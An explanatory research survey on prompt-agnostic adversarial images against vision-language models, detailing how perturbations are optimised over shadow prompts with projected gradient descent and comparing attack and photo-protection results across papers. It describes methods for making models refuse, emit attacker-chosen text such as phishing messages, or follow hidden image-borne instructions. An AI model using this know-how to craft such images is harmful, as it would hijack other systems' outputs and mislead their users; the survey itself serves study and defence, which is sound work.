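# Prompt-agnostic adversarial attacks and the limits of shadow prompts

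## What does it mean for an adversarial image to work under any prompt?

An adversarial image is an ordinary image with a small change to its pixels, computed to make a machine-learning model answer wrongly. Early work dealt with classifiers, whose only job is to label an image. A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text, so the same image can be paired with any question. An attack on a VLM is prompt-agnostic if the attacker intends the altered image to mislead the model whatever the prompt is.

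Someone might alter the pixels in a photograph of a red bus outside a station so that a VLM answers "What colour is the bus?" with "Sorry, I cannot assist with it". If a second person uploads the same altered file and asks "What kind of vehicle is this?", the model may refuse or answer normally. If a third person attaches the file but asks for the capital of Portugal, the model will usually answer Lisbon.

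In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran essentially this experiment on three open VLMs. They optimised each image against one question using projected gradient descent, the standard method, then tested it with that question, similar questions, and questions unrelated to the picture. The figures below are attack success rates (ASR), the share of image-prompt pairs on which the attack achieves its goal, here a reply the attacker chose in advance.

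| Model attacked | Same question | Similar questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.692 | 0.520 | 0.238 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 0.928 | 0.341 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.268 | 0.122 | 0.016 |

The first drop on LLaVA-1.5 is within the spread that Wang and colleagues report (0.692 ± 0.178 against 0.520 ± 0.159), so it is weak evidence. The drop on InternVL-2.5 is clearly larger than the spread. An attack that does better on the original question doesn't necessarily do better on similar ones. VMA, a rival method in the same comparison, beat projected gradient descent on the original question for all three models, but on InternVL-2.5 it fell to 0.035 on similar questions, about a tenth of projected gradient descent's score.

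*An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024), which named cross-prompt transfer, had reported the same weakness two years earlier. An image optimised on a single prompt made OpenFlamingo-9B output "unknown" on 22% of test prompts. The rate was 39% for questions specific to that image and 5% for requests for a caption.

### Where the question enters the model

The wording of a question matters even though the attacker changed only pixels, because of how a VLM is built. *Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a VLM generally has three parts. A vision encoder turns the pixels into feature vectors. A connecting module converts those features into visual tokens, which are vectors the language model can process alongside words. The language model then writes the answer. Designs differ in how early the prompt enters this process.

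Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, gave their model LLaVA a very simple connector. If g is the vision encoder and x the image, the visual tokens are

H = W · g(x)

where W is a learned matrix that maps image features into the space of the language model's word vectors. The question appears nowhere in this formula. It meets the picture only inside the language model, which receives visual tokens and text tokens in one sequence. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of VLM designs, describes the connector as a small neural network instead of a single matrix, but no text passes through that version either.

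InstructBLIP (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt earlier, in its connector. This connector, the Q-Former, has a fixed set of learned query vectors that pull information out of the encoder's features. The model feeds the instruction text into the Q-Former too, where it interacts with the query vectors before they collect anything from the image. A question about the bus and a question about the weather therefore give the language model different visual tokens from the same image. When Dai and colleagues stopped feeding the instruction into the Q-Former, accuracy on the image questions of the ScienceQA benchmark fell from 70.4% to 63.4%.

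BLIP-2, the model InstructBLIP was built from, normally extracts the same visual tokens for every prompt. But in the version fine-tuned for visual question answering, the Q-Former also receives the question, according to *BLIP-2* (2023). So you can't always tell from a model's name whether its visual tokens depend on the prompt.

*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) instead compresses the features of each image into 64 visual tokens without looking at the text. It then inserts new layers between the existing layers of the language model, and in each new layer the text positions attend to the visual tokens. An image's tokens are therefore the same for every question, but what the language model takes from them at each new layer depends on the question's wording.

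An adversarial perturbation changes LLaVA's visual tokens in the same way under every prompt, so whether the attack works with a new prompt depends on how the language model processes those tokens alongside the new text. In InstructBLIP, the prompt can also alter how the perturbation changes the visual tokens.

That may make InstructBLIP slightly harder to attack in practice. Shao and colleagues used fifty general stand-in questions to optimise images that trigger refusals. For questions about the image, the average refusal rate was 0.81 on InstructBLIP and 0.90 on LLaVA-1.5. They suspect the Q-Former explains the difference, but because of its size rather than its access to the prompt. Qwen2.5-VL, which has a different connector, had a rate of 0.82, so we can't isolate the effect of where the text enters from these figures.

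### The perturbation, and one step of making it

The adversarial perturbation δ is the change to the pixels, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the budget of 8/255 that Shao and colleagues use lets each value move up or down by at most 8. Luo and colleagues allow 16/255, so their success rates come from a looser constraint.

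To search within the budget, the attacker needs a number that says how far the model is from the desired reply. Call the reply y, a sequence of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and the question q. The usual loss is

L = − Σ log P(yₜ | x + δ, q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to each token of the reply, given the altered image, the question q and the earlier tokens of the reply. Because the loss depends on q, every pixel change the attacker derives from it is computed for that question.

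Projected gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which is how the loss changes with each pixel value. It then moves every value by a fixed amount α against the sign of its gradient and returns any value outside the budget to the budget's edge. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this the standard attack on image classifiers, and most work on VLMs also uses it.

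Suppose the budget is 8 levels and the step is 2. One colour value was 120 in the original photograph and is 127 after some earlier steps. Its gradient is −0.03, so raising the value lowers the loss, and the step takes it to 129. The permitted range is 112 to 128, so the projection returns it to 128. Another value began at 200, is now 197 and has a gradient of +0.0004. The step takes it to 195, which is within its range of 192 to 208, so the projection leaves it unchanged. Both steps are 2 levels, even though the second gradient is far smaller, because the method uses only the gradient's sign. Each step updates all 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 pixel image at once. Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Answer It or Not?*, repeat the step 1,650 times per image.

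Computing the gradient requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the target model's weights. With black-box access, the attacker has neither weights nor gradients. Most experiments on prompt-agnostic images are white-box, so the attacker's main uncertainty is what question the model will be asked.

The worked step is for a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses the reply. An untargeted attack only has to push the model away from its original answer, so the attacker increases the loss on that answer instead. Luo and colleagues count a targeted attack as successful only if the output matches the target text exactly. They count an untargeted attack as successful if the output differs at all from the answer to the clean image, so a harmless rewording would qualify. When Bai and colleagues made images against BLIP-2 and tried them on InstructBLIP, the reply changed for 53.8%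 of the privacy-related prompts but became the target word "Unknown" for only 9.6%.

### The query arrives after the image is finished

What separates the prompt-agnostic problem from ordinary adversarial examples is the order of events. The attacker fixes δ first. The user query q comes later, from a distribution Q that the attacker doesn't know and can't influence. Formally, the task is to

choose δ to maximise Pr[ f(x + δ, q) meets the goal ] for q drawn from Q, with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

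where f is the VLM. If the attacker could see q first, a fresh δ for each question would do, and the "same question" column in the table above measures that easier game. Here a single δ has to serve for all of them.

An attack that works for "all" prompts could succeed for most queries that people actually send (the weak sense) or for every query that anyone could send (the strong sense). Luo and colleagues define the property in the strong sense, as misleading the model regardless of the prompt, but they measure an average over test prompts, which can only provide evidence for the weak sense. The attacker can't optimise the weak version directly either, because Q is unknown. The usual workaround is to average the loss over a list of shadow prompts, which are invented questions that stand in for the real ones.

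The query q is all the text that accompanies the image, including earlier turns, because a chatbot keeps the conversation so far in its context. Shao and colleagues asked the model the same question several times in a row, and with general shadow questions the refusal rate fell from 88% to about 70% as the context grew.

### Transfer across prompts, images and models

An adversarial image transfers when it works under conditions different from those it was made under. Three conditions can vary. Transfer across prompts means that the image works on the same model when the question changes. Transfer across images means that the same perturbation δ works when added to a different photograph. Transfer across models means that the finished image works on another VLM. The literature uses "universal" for all three, so the term is ambiguous on its own. Bai and colleagues use it for perturbations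 that work across many prompts, while Shao and colleagues use it for one that works across several models.

An attack that transfers across prompts won't necessarily transfer across images or models. Luo and colleagues varied prompts and images together and found success rates near zero. Rates were also near zero when they moved images between models with clearly different architectures, and about 10% between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. That last figure is surprisingly low, since InstructBLIP keeps BLIP-2's vision encoder unchanged. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), by contrast, warns that an image made against one open model can be used against any system with the same architecture or vision encoder. The two may be compatible, because the 2026 attack targets the vision encoder's output, whereas Luo and colleagues compute their loss on the language model's text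 output. In their experiments, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP have different language models.

### Who wants an image like this

*Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who puts an image on a website, in a marketing email or in a job applicant's CV, and an unsuspecting user who shows it to a chatbot. The chatbot then outputs text of the attacker's choosing, such as a phishing message, or follows a hidden instruction for the rest of the conversation. The user is the victim, and the attacker neither sees nor controls what the user types. Bagdasaryan and colleagues propose to approximate this unknown text with "known queries from some plausible set". Their demonstrations are weak evidence that this works, because the user's first query in the image examples was always "Can you describe this image?",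 and they put no limit on the size of the perturbation.

Shao and colleagues consider a photo's owner, who posts personal pictures and wants to stop strangers from running open-weight models over them in bulk to extract names or locations. Their tool, ImageProtector, perturbs each picture before upload so that the model refuses to discuss it. The owner can't change the model or the strangers' questions. White-box access is a fair assumption here, since anyone can download an open-weight model, but it doesn't hold for closed commercial ones. Protection also takes a lot of compute. One picture took 45.6 GPU-minutes against LLaVA-1.5 when the owner didn't know the exact question.

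The mathematics is the same for the attacker and the owner, but the owner has the harder job. An attacker benefits from partial success, and the typical user of a planted image asks a predictable question. The owner faces a stranger who can rephrase after a refusal, and a single answer may reveal the location. An average success rate of 90% is therefore excellent for the attacker but not very reassuring for the owner.

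Some photo owners may not want a model to fail under every prompt. Bai and colleagues argue that a protected photo should block "How old is this woman?" and still allow "Is there any building?" On BLIP-2, a strong prompt-agnostic method forced the reply "Unknown" on 93.8% of the privacy-related prompts, but kept the answers essentially intact on only 43.1% of harmless questions. Their own perturbation, which they optimised on both kinds of question, scored 93.0% and 92.4% on the same two measures.

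## How is a perturbation optimised over shadow prompts?

An attacker can't run gradient descent directly on the task set out above, which is to maximise the chance of success over queries from an unknown distribution Q. Success is yes or no, so it has no useful gradient, and the attacker has no access to Q. Minimising the loss L solves the first problem, because L falls gradually as the model assigns more probability to the chosen reply. The ideal perturbation would then minimise

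E[ L(x + δ, q) ] for q drawn from Q, with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

where E is the expected value, meaning the average over all queries weighted by how often users send them. Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026), in *PrivMark*, write a privacy goal in this form and call it intractable, partly because the range of possible prompts is open-ended. The usual way round this is to write down k shadow prompts q₁ to qₖ and minimise their average loss instead:

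(1/k) · [ L(x + δ, q₁) + … + L(x + δ, qₖ) ], with the same limits on δ

Luo and colleagues call this method Multi-P and its single-prompt version Single-P. They write a sum where others write an average, but the same δ minimises both. Q doesn't appear in the formula, so a low average loss is evidence about real queries only to the extent that the shadow prompts resemble them.

Shao and colleagues first state their goal as maximising the average probability of a refusal over the list, but then switch to minimising the average negative logarithm of that probability, which is smoother to optimise. The switch also changes which perturbation is best. Suppose one perturbation makes the model refuse with probability 0.98 on one question and 0.02 on another, while a second gives 0.50 on both. The average probability is 0.50 for each, but the average loss is 1.97 for the first and 0.69 for the second.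 Minimising the loss therefore favours a perturbation that works tolerably on every listed question.

In a targeted attack, the target reply is the same for every question. An untargeted attack needs a separate reference answer for each question, so the attacker first runs the model on the clean image with every shadow prompt and records its answers. The attacker then optimises the perturbation to push the model away from those answers. *QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) does this even with questions unrelated to the image, since the model answers them anyway.

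### The loop

Compared with the single-question attack, the main change is in which questions the attacker uses at each step. Starting from δ = 0, ImageProtector repeats the following:

1. Draw a small random batch of questions from the list.
2. Run the model on the altered image with each question in the batch, and average the losses.
3. Compute the gradient of that average with respect to every colour value.
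4. Take one signed step and project back into the perturbation budget, exactly as in the single-question attack.

Using a batch of questions at each step saves time. Zhang and colleagues found that an attack using all fifty target questions at every step took 7,788 seconds, compared with 208 seconds for one question. With batches, the compute time per step depends on the batch size, not the length of the list. Shao and colleagues report 45.6 GPU-minutes per image whether the list has ten questions or fifty.

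Luo and colleagues draw only one question per step. Shao and colleagues varied the batch size and found that the refusal rate rose from 0.82 with one question to 0.86 with about three, then levelled off. This four-point difference is weak evidence because they tested only 100 image-question pairs. Changing the batch may matter more than its size. When Zhang and colleagues drew a different small batch of random questions at each step, the attacked model's score on a standard question-answering test fell from 44.9 to 41.1 out of 100, where a lower score means a stronger attack.

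### Three prompts that partly disagree

This example uses three shadow prompts for the photograph of the red bus and three of the photograph's colour values, A, B and C. The gradients below are invented. A negative gradient means raising the colour value by one level lowers the loss for that prompt.

| Shadow prompt | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the bus? | −0.03 | +0.05 | +0.06 |
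| How many people are there? | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Where was this taken? | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Average | −0.03 | 0.00 | +0.01 |

With a step of 2 levels and all three prompts in the batch, the attacker raises A by 2, leaves B alone and lowers C by 2. Multiplying each gradient by the corresponding change and adding the results gives the approximate change in loss for each prompt. The attack improves on all three, with changes of −0.18 for the colour question, −0.02 for the people question and −0.04 for the location question.

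An attacker who used only the colour question would also have lowered B by 2. The loss on that question would fall further, by 0.28, but the loss on the people question would rise by 0.06, which is how a perturbation made for one question can fail on another. Averaging keeps the change to A, which helps with every question on the list, and cancels the change to B, which helps with one question but hurts the others.

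Raising C would make the chosen reply more likely on two of the three questions, but the attacker lowers it because the colour question has a much larger gradient. A question's gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability of the chosen reply approaches one, so large gradients tend to come from questions on which the model is still unlikely to give that reply. Questions that already produce the reply therefore contribute little to the average, and the ones that still get a normal answer dominate it.

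Drawing one question per step gives a different result because the attacker takes the sign of each question's gradient separately, without averaging the gradients first. If the gradients stayed fixed, three steps with one question each would raise A by 6 and both B and C by 2. The loss would fall by 0.22 on the people question and 0.30 on the location question, but rise by 0.04 on the colour question. In a real run, the gradients change after every step and each question comes up many times, so the attacker has many chances to correct this increase.

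These calculations use only the questions on the list. If a fourth, unlisted question had a gradient of +0.10 at A, raising A would make the attack worse on that question, and the attacker couldn't tell from the average loss.

### Where the questions come from

The attacker's knowledge determines how closely the list can match the real queries. Shao and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge. If the attacker knows the exact question, the list contains only that question. If the attacker can only guess what someone will want to know, a language model rewords one example question ten times. One example asks what a white sign tells pedestrians not to do, and the rewordings ask the same thing using words such as "prohibited", "warned" and "restriction". If the attacker knows nothing, GPT-4 writes fifty general questions a user might ask about an uploaded image, such as "What objects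 are present in this image?" and "What is the text in this image?"

Luo and colleagues wrote their general questions by hand, along with prompts that ask for a caption or a classification, and took questions about specific images from the VQA-v2 dataset. Their default list has ten prompts. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions about 24 kinds of private information, including credit cards, passports and driving licences, and discarded the unsuitable ones, ending with ten questions for each kind.

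Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of building a list. They drew ten questions at random from the 214,354 in the VQA-v2 validation set, drew ten of different types, or had a VLM write ten questions about the image under attack. As a reference, they also used the fifty questions on which they would later test the model. InstructBLIP scored 78.0 on clean images. The scores after the attack were:

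| Source of the questions | Score after attack |
|---|---|
| The fifty test questions themselves | 44.4 |
| Ten random questions | 44.9 |
| Ten random questions of different types | 43.9 |
| Ten questions written for the image | 43.3 |

Results varied by about one point between random draws, so the source of the questions made almost no difference. With a second optimisation method, questions written for the image had a slightly clearer advantage, 39.4 against 41.9 for random ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that image-related questions aren't worth the extra computation, and admit they can't explain why irrelevant questions work so well.

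That conclusion holds for their loss, which they compute on the Q-Former's output before the language model writes anything. The choice of questions mattered much more when they used an end-to-end loss, the kind in the formulas above. Using the fifty test questions lowered the score to 42.4, but using 25 random questions lowered it only to 54.5. A Multi-P attacker therefore has more reason to choose the questions carefully than the table suggests.

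A narrow list of shadow prompts can limit a perturbation's effect to similar questions. Bai and colleagues ran Multi-P on BLIP-2 with a budget of 16/255, optimising on a fifth of their privacy questions and testing the images on all of them. The model replied "Unknown" to 84.0% of the privacy questions. Even if the attack succeeded on every question used in optimisation, it must also have succeeded on at least about 80% of the rest. But the model gave essentially its original answer to 82.0% of harmless general questions. That suited the photo's owner, but it would not suit an attacker who wanted every answer to fail.

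### ImageProtector's results

ImageProtector is the most extensive test of the averaged objective with an end-to-end loss. *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method as an attack that a company could use to frustrate its competitors' users, by posting perturbed images online that make the competitors' models refuse ordinary requests. The 2026 version keeps the algorithm but intends it for photo owners, and adds two newer models. Both papers report the same figures for the four older models, so those figures are 2024 results and not a replication.

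For each image, Shao and colleagues pick one of ten refusal sentences at random, such as "Sorry, I can't provide that information", and optimise the perturbation, within a budget of 8/255, to make the model output that sentence. They test six open models with questions about images from four datasets. VQAv2 and GQA ask about everyday scenes, and TextVQA asks about writing in the picture. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces without questions, so GPT-4 wrote ten, including "Where does this person live?" and "Does this person have any health issues?"

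They sampled 100 image-question pairs per dataset, ran each pair through the model three times and had GPT-4 judge whether the answer was a refusal. Any refusal counts, so the test is more lenient than that of Luo and colleagues, who require an exact match with the target sentence. The table gives the refusal rate on questions about the image, averaged over the four datasets.

| Model | Exact (1 question) | Similar (10) | General (50) |
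|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The 0.95 shows roughly how well the optimisation works when the attacker knows the question. It doesn't measure cross-prompt transfer, because the test question was the one in the list. Not knowing the question lowers the score by nine points on average. The drop is larger on the two models added in 2026, at 17 points for Phi-4-multimodal and 16 for Qwen2.5-VL, while on MiniGPT-4 the general list did better than the exact question. Two newer models are too few to show that recent models are more sensitive to the prompt, but an average based mostly on 2023 models may understate the drop on newer ones.

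Shao and colleagues also asked questions unrelated to the image, taken from a general-knowledge dataset, such as "What is a likely consequence of ignorance of rules?" This can happen when a user changes the subject while the image is still in the conversation. With the general list of shadow questions, the models refused 84% of the time, almost as often as on questions about the image. The rates with the exact and similar lists were 94% and 90%, but the general list is the relevant one here because its questions are all about images and the test questions are not.

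These results count against the strongest form of the claim that shadow prompts can't generalise. GPT-4 wrote the fifty questions without seeing the photographs or the test questions, and the perturbations still caused refusals on most questions about the image and most about other things. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues described earlier, perturbations optimised on a single question succeeded on 1.6% of unrelated questions on Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 80% for ImageProtector. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Wang and colleagues required a reply chosen in advance, but ImageProtector's looser definition of success is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

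With 100 pairs, a refusal rate of 0.86 has a standard error of about 0.035, so small differences between individual models and datasets mean little. The test questions are also mostly short and direct, like the ones GPT-4 wrote, so the results are only weak evidence of what happens when instructions are long or when someone tries to get around the refusal.

### What the earlier methods lacked

Shao and colleagues compared ImageProtector with two earlier attacks that they had adapted to produce refusals. On LLaVA-1.5 with VQAv2 and general questions, ImageProtector reached a refusal rate of 0.88, compared with 0.51 for a method based on work by Bagdasaryan and colleagues and 0.02 for one based on a jailbreaking attack by Qi and colleagues.

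The method based on Qi and colleagues uses no shadow questions. It optimises the image with an empty text prompt, so the perturbation is never optimised to work alongside a question. The perturbation still reduced the model's accuracy from 0.92 to 0.48, but the wrong answers were hardly ever refusals. The comparison shows that some text is needed during optimisation, but not that the attacker needs fifty questions. A comparison with one or five questions would be more informative.

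Most of the gap between 0.88 and 0.51 exists even when the attacker knows the exact question and doesn't need shadow prompts. In that case, ImageProtector reached 0.94, while the method based on Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached only 0.65. That method takes a separate optimisation step for each token of the refusal, whereas ImageProtector optimises the whole sentence in each step.

ImageProtector takes 10.2 GPU-minutes per image when the owner knows the exact question and 45.6 minutes, about four and a half times as long, when the owner doesn't. A variant that uses the gradient's actual values instead of its signs reached 0.91 with general questions, three points higher, but took 61.2 minutes.

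Counting refusals may understate how much the perturbation disrupts the model. In the same test, the model refused 88% of the time and answered correctly only 3% of the time, so most of its other answers were wrong. A photo's owner might be content with that, provided the wrong answers don't cause problems.

### A test by another group

Xing and colleagues ran ImageProtector as a baseline for their own privacy method. They asked direct questions about people in photographs, such as "What is the person's race?", and counted refusals by matching typical refusal phrases. They also measured accuracy on OK-VQA, a set of questions about pictures that is unrelated to privacy. All figures are percentages.

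| Model | Refusals, clean image | Refusals, ImageProtector | OK-VQA accuracy, clean image | OK-VQA accuracy, ImageProtector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2.8 | 76.5 | 62.3 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 9.0 | 96.6 | 63.1 | 31.4 |
| InternVL3 | 53.7 | 64.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The refusal rates on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL confirm that the method works outside Shao and colleagues' own tests. The result on InternVL3, which they didn't test, is much less encouraging. That model already refuses more than half of these questions on clean images, and the perturbation adds only about ten percentage points.

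The drop in accuracy is also smaller than the fall from 0.92 to 0.03 that Shao and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5. In the test by Xing and colleagues, the same model kept about half of its accuracy on ordinary questions. They present the lost accuracy as a fault because they want a protected photo to remain useful, and they have an interest in showing the weaknesses of a rival method. But for an attacker who wants the model to fail whatever the user asks, the accuracy it kept is a clear shortfall.

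## What happens in experiments when more shadow prompts are added?

An attacker whose image fails on some questions can add more questions to the list of shadow prompts. Three groups have tested this with an end-to-end loss, which depends on the model's written answer. In all three tests, extra shadow prompts soon stopped helping much. It is less clear why this happens or how much stronger the attack would be if the attacker knew the real questions.

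### From one prompt to a hundred

Luo and colleagues tested this most directly. They optimised images with 1, 5, 10, 50 or 100 prompts, within a budget of 16/255, and counted how often the model answered exactly "unknown". The four kinds of test prompt were general questions that suit any picture, questions specific to one picture, requests to classify the picture, and requests for a caption. The overall success rate is the unweighted average of the four rates.

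| Shadow prompts | OpenFlamingo-9B | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first four extra prompts. Luo and colleagues call the gains beyond ten prompts marginal, but there were none on these two models. They describe the same pattern for InstructBLIP but show its results only as a curve.

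On OpenFlamingo, the fall from 0.62 to 0.57 is several times larger than the spread between runs, about 0.01. That doesn't prove that longer prompt lists caused the fall, because the spread may not reflect chance variation in which prompts the attacker draws. In *Revisiting CroPA*, Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments and confirmed that the benefit of extra prompts levels off quickly.

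For untargeted attacks, the list matters even less. One prompt gave an overall rate of 0.61, five gave 0.66 and a hundred gave 0.68.

### Why the curve might flatten

Luo and colleagues' results show that, on OpenFlamingo, a perturbation within the same budget can do better than Multi-P, the plain averaging method. CroPA, their method that also adjusts the prompts during optimisation, reached a success rate of 0.74 with ten prompts. Doubling Multi-P's budget to 32/255 raised its overall success rate only from 0.62 to 0.64. Success on image-specific questions rose from 0.86 to 0.95, but success on classification fell from 0.64 to 0.47.

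Long lists may also need longer runs. Multi-P draws one prompt per step, so in a run of 1,900 steps, the longest that Luo and colleagues plot, each prompt comes up about 190 times on a list of ten but only about 19 times on a list of a hundred. Even with ten prompts, the attack needed more than 1,000 steps to pass 0.6. If the longer lists got no extra steps, some of the plateau may be due to unfinished optimisation. The success rate on the shadow prompts themselves would help to settle this, since a high rate alongside failure on held-out prompts would suggest a problem with the list, while low rates on both would suggest that the attack needs more steps.

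Many of the prompts are also near copies of each other. The pool of general questions includes almost identically worded ones about whether a bus, a mailbox or a mountain is visible, and dozens of others that begin with "How many". Adding another similar question probably pushes the pixels in much the same direction as those already on the list. That would explain why a hundred prompts do no better than ten, but it's a guess based on the wording, and the experiment didn't measure it.

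### Comparing random questions with the true ones

Unlike Luo and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues include a comparison with an attacker who knows the questions in advance. They attacked the Vicuna-7B version of InstructBLIP on 32 images with fifty questions each, within a budget of 8/255. They optimised either on random questions, most of them irrelevant to the image, or on the fifty test questions.

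The VQA score compares each answer with ten human answers, and a lower score means a stronger attack.

| Questions used in the attack | VQA score | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 78.00 | |
| 1 random | 62.81 | ±1.34 |
| 5 random | 58.46 | ±0.66 |
| 10 random | 57.61 | ±1.50 |
| 15 random | 55.08 | ±1.85 |
| 20 random | 55.42 | ±0.72 |
| 25 random | 54.53 | ±1.40 |
| The 50 true questions | 42.41 | |

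Using one random question lowers the score by about 15 points, and adding another 24 lowers it by 8 more. Using the true questions instead lowers it by a further 12 points, which is the clearest direct measure of what the random questions fail to cover.

Both attacks use the same model, images, loss, budget and number of steps. With the true questions, the attack brings the score down to 42.41 within that budget, so neither the budget nor the model's robustness explains why random questions leave it at 54.53. The attack also averages the loss over the whole list at every step, so no question is neglected, as some might be in Luo and colleagues' test.

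ImageProtector's results allow a similar but less direct comparison. Its refusal rate was nine points lower when the photo's owner did not know the question. But an owner who knows the question makes a separate perturbation for it, so the nine-point drop reflects both not knowing the questions and using one perturbation for many of them. In Zhang and colleagues' test, each image gets a single perturbation that has to work on all fifty questions, whether or not the attacker knows them.

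Length may account for part of the 12-point gap, since the true list is twice as long as the longest random one. The true list is also the test, so 42.41 is the score on questions that the attack has already seen. A list of fifty different but well-chosen questions about the same images would probably score between the random lists and the true one.

A run with just one of the true questions brought the score to 57.07, about the same as with ten random questions. So a relevant question seems to be as effective as several irrelevant ones under this loss, although Zhang and colleagues report no spread for the one-question run.

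The gap also varies with the set-up. It was 15 points with a second optimisation method, which penalises large pixel changes instead of capping them. On a version of InstructBLIP with a different language model, FlanT5-XL, the two methods gave gaps of 9 and 11 points. The gap almost vanished with a feature-level loss, which does not use the language model's answer. Both the loss and the questions therefore affect what counts as missing coverage.

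Lengthening the random list from 1 question to 5 lowered the score by 4.4 points, and going from 5 to 25 lowered it by another 3.9, or about 4 points for each fivefold increase. At that rate, the list would need three more fivefold increases, to roughly 3,000 questions, to close a gap of 12 points. This is a crude extrapolation from noisy figures, and Luo and colleagues' flat results between 10 and 100 prompts suggest that the improvement could stop much sooner.

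The gap between random and true questions depends on the type of question. For open-ended questions, such as what colour something is, the score was 33.65 with 25 random questions and fell to 17.56 with the true questions. For yes/no questions, the scores were 80.79 and 71.13. For counting questions, the gap was only 4 points, but it grew to 13 with the second optimisation method, so the smaller figure isn't reliable.

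Zhang and colleagues ran the attack with 25 random questions on four versions of InstructBLIP and four of BLIP-2. The InstructBLIP versions lost between 22% and 33% of their clean scores. Three of the BLIP-2 versions lost more than half, and the fourth lost 24%. This pattern would be expected if attacks using random questions work less well on a model whose Q-Former reads the prompt, as InstructBLIP's does. But InstructBLIP has also had extra training on instructions and starts from higher scores, so the comparison can't show whether the Q-Former causes the difference.

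### More questions and more steps in ImageProtector

Shao and colleagues found a much higher plateau. On LLaVA-1.5 with questions from VQAv2, the refusal rate rose from 0.86 with twenty general shadow questions to 0.88 with more than forty, then stayed level. They recommend using at least forty, but a two-point difference is within sampling error for 100 image-question pairs, so twenty may have been enough.

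These rates are far higher than Luo and colleagues' 0.62, but much of the difference comes from what the two groups tested. The 0.62 is an overall figure that includes captions and classification. On image-specific questions, which also come from VQA-v2, Luo and colleagues reached 0.86 with ten prompts on OpenFlamingo. The models, budgets and definitions of success all differ, so the close match is partly luck. Still, it suggests that both methods work well on short questions about a picture and that the low overall figure comes largely from other kinds of request.

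Running the optimisation for longer can make ImageProtector less effective. When the shadow question is the same as the test question, the refusal rate rises with the number of steps and levels off after about 1,000. With similar or general shadow questions, it rises at first but declines after 1,500 steps. Shao and colleagues say this is likely overfitting, where the perturbation fits the listed questions more closely but works less well on others.

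Overfitting is the paper's interpretation of the measured decline in the refusal rate. The run with the exact question supports this interpretation, because the attack can't overfit to the wrong question in that run and the refusal rate doesn't fall. Stronger evidence would be a loss that keeps falling on the listed questions while refusals on held-out questions become rarer.

To limit the problem, Shao and colleagues stop early if the loss stays below 0.001 for 30 steps in a row. At that level, the model gives the chosen refusal to the listed questions with a probability of about 99.9%, so further steps can barely raise that probability.

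The ImageProtector paper also attributes a second decline to overfitting. The refusal rate was highest at a budget of 8/255 and fell when larger changes were allowed. But when Luo and colleagues raised the budget from 8/255 to 16/255, Multi-P's overall success on OpenFlamingo increased from 0.39 to 0.62. They also report no decline with more steps, in runs of up to 1,900. Overfitting may well explain ImageProtector's results, but the step count and budget at which it begins don't carry over to other models and targets.

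### The requests that escape

The averages don't show the large differences between kinds of request. The table gives Luo and colleagues' results for Multi-P. The first four columns of figures are for the target "unknown", and the last is for an untargeted attack.

| Kind of prompt | OpenFlamingo, 1 prompt | OpenFlamingo, 10 | OpenFlamingo, 100 | BLIP-2, 10 | Untargeted, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
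| General question | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Image-specific question | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Classification | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Caption | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

On OpenFlamingo, an image optimised with ten prompts works on 86% of image-specific questions but only 31% of caption requests, and using a hundred prompts doesn't raise the caption rate. The overall rate of 62% weights each kind of prompt equally, so the rate in real use would depend on what users ask for. It would be about 77% if they only asked questions, split evenly between general and image-specific ones, and about 48% if they only wanted captions and classifications.

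On BLIP-2, the success rate for caption requests is 0.67, almost the same as for general questions, so caption requests are not inherently hard to cover. The success rate also depends on the target reply. On OpenFlamingo, attacks trained with ten shadow prompts succeeded on 60% of caption requests when the target was "I am sorry", but on only 2% when it was "not sure". Luo and colleagues found no link between the success rate and the meaning, length or frequency of the target text.

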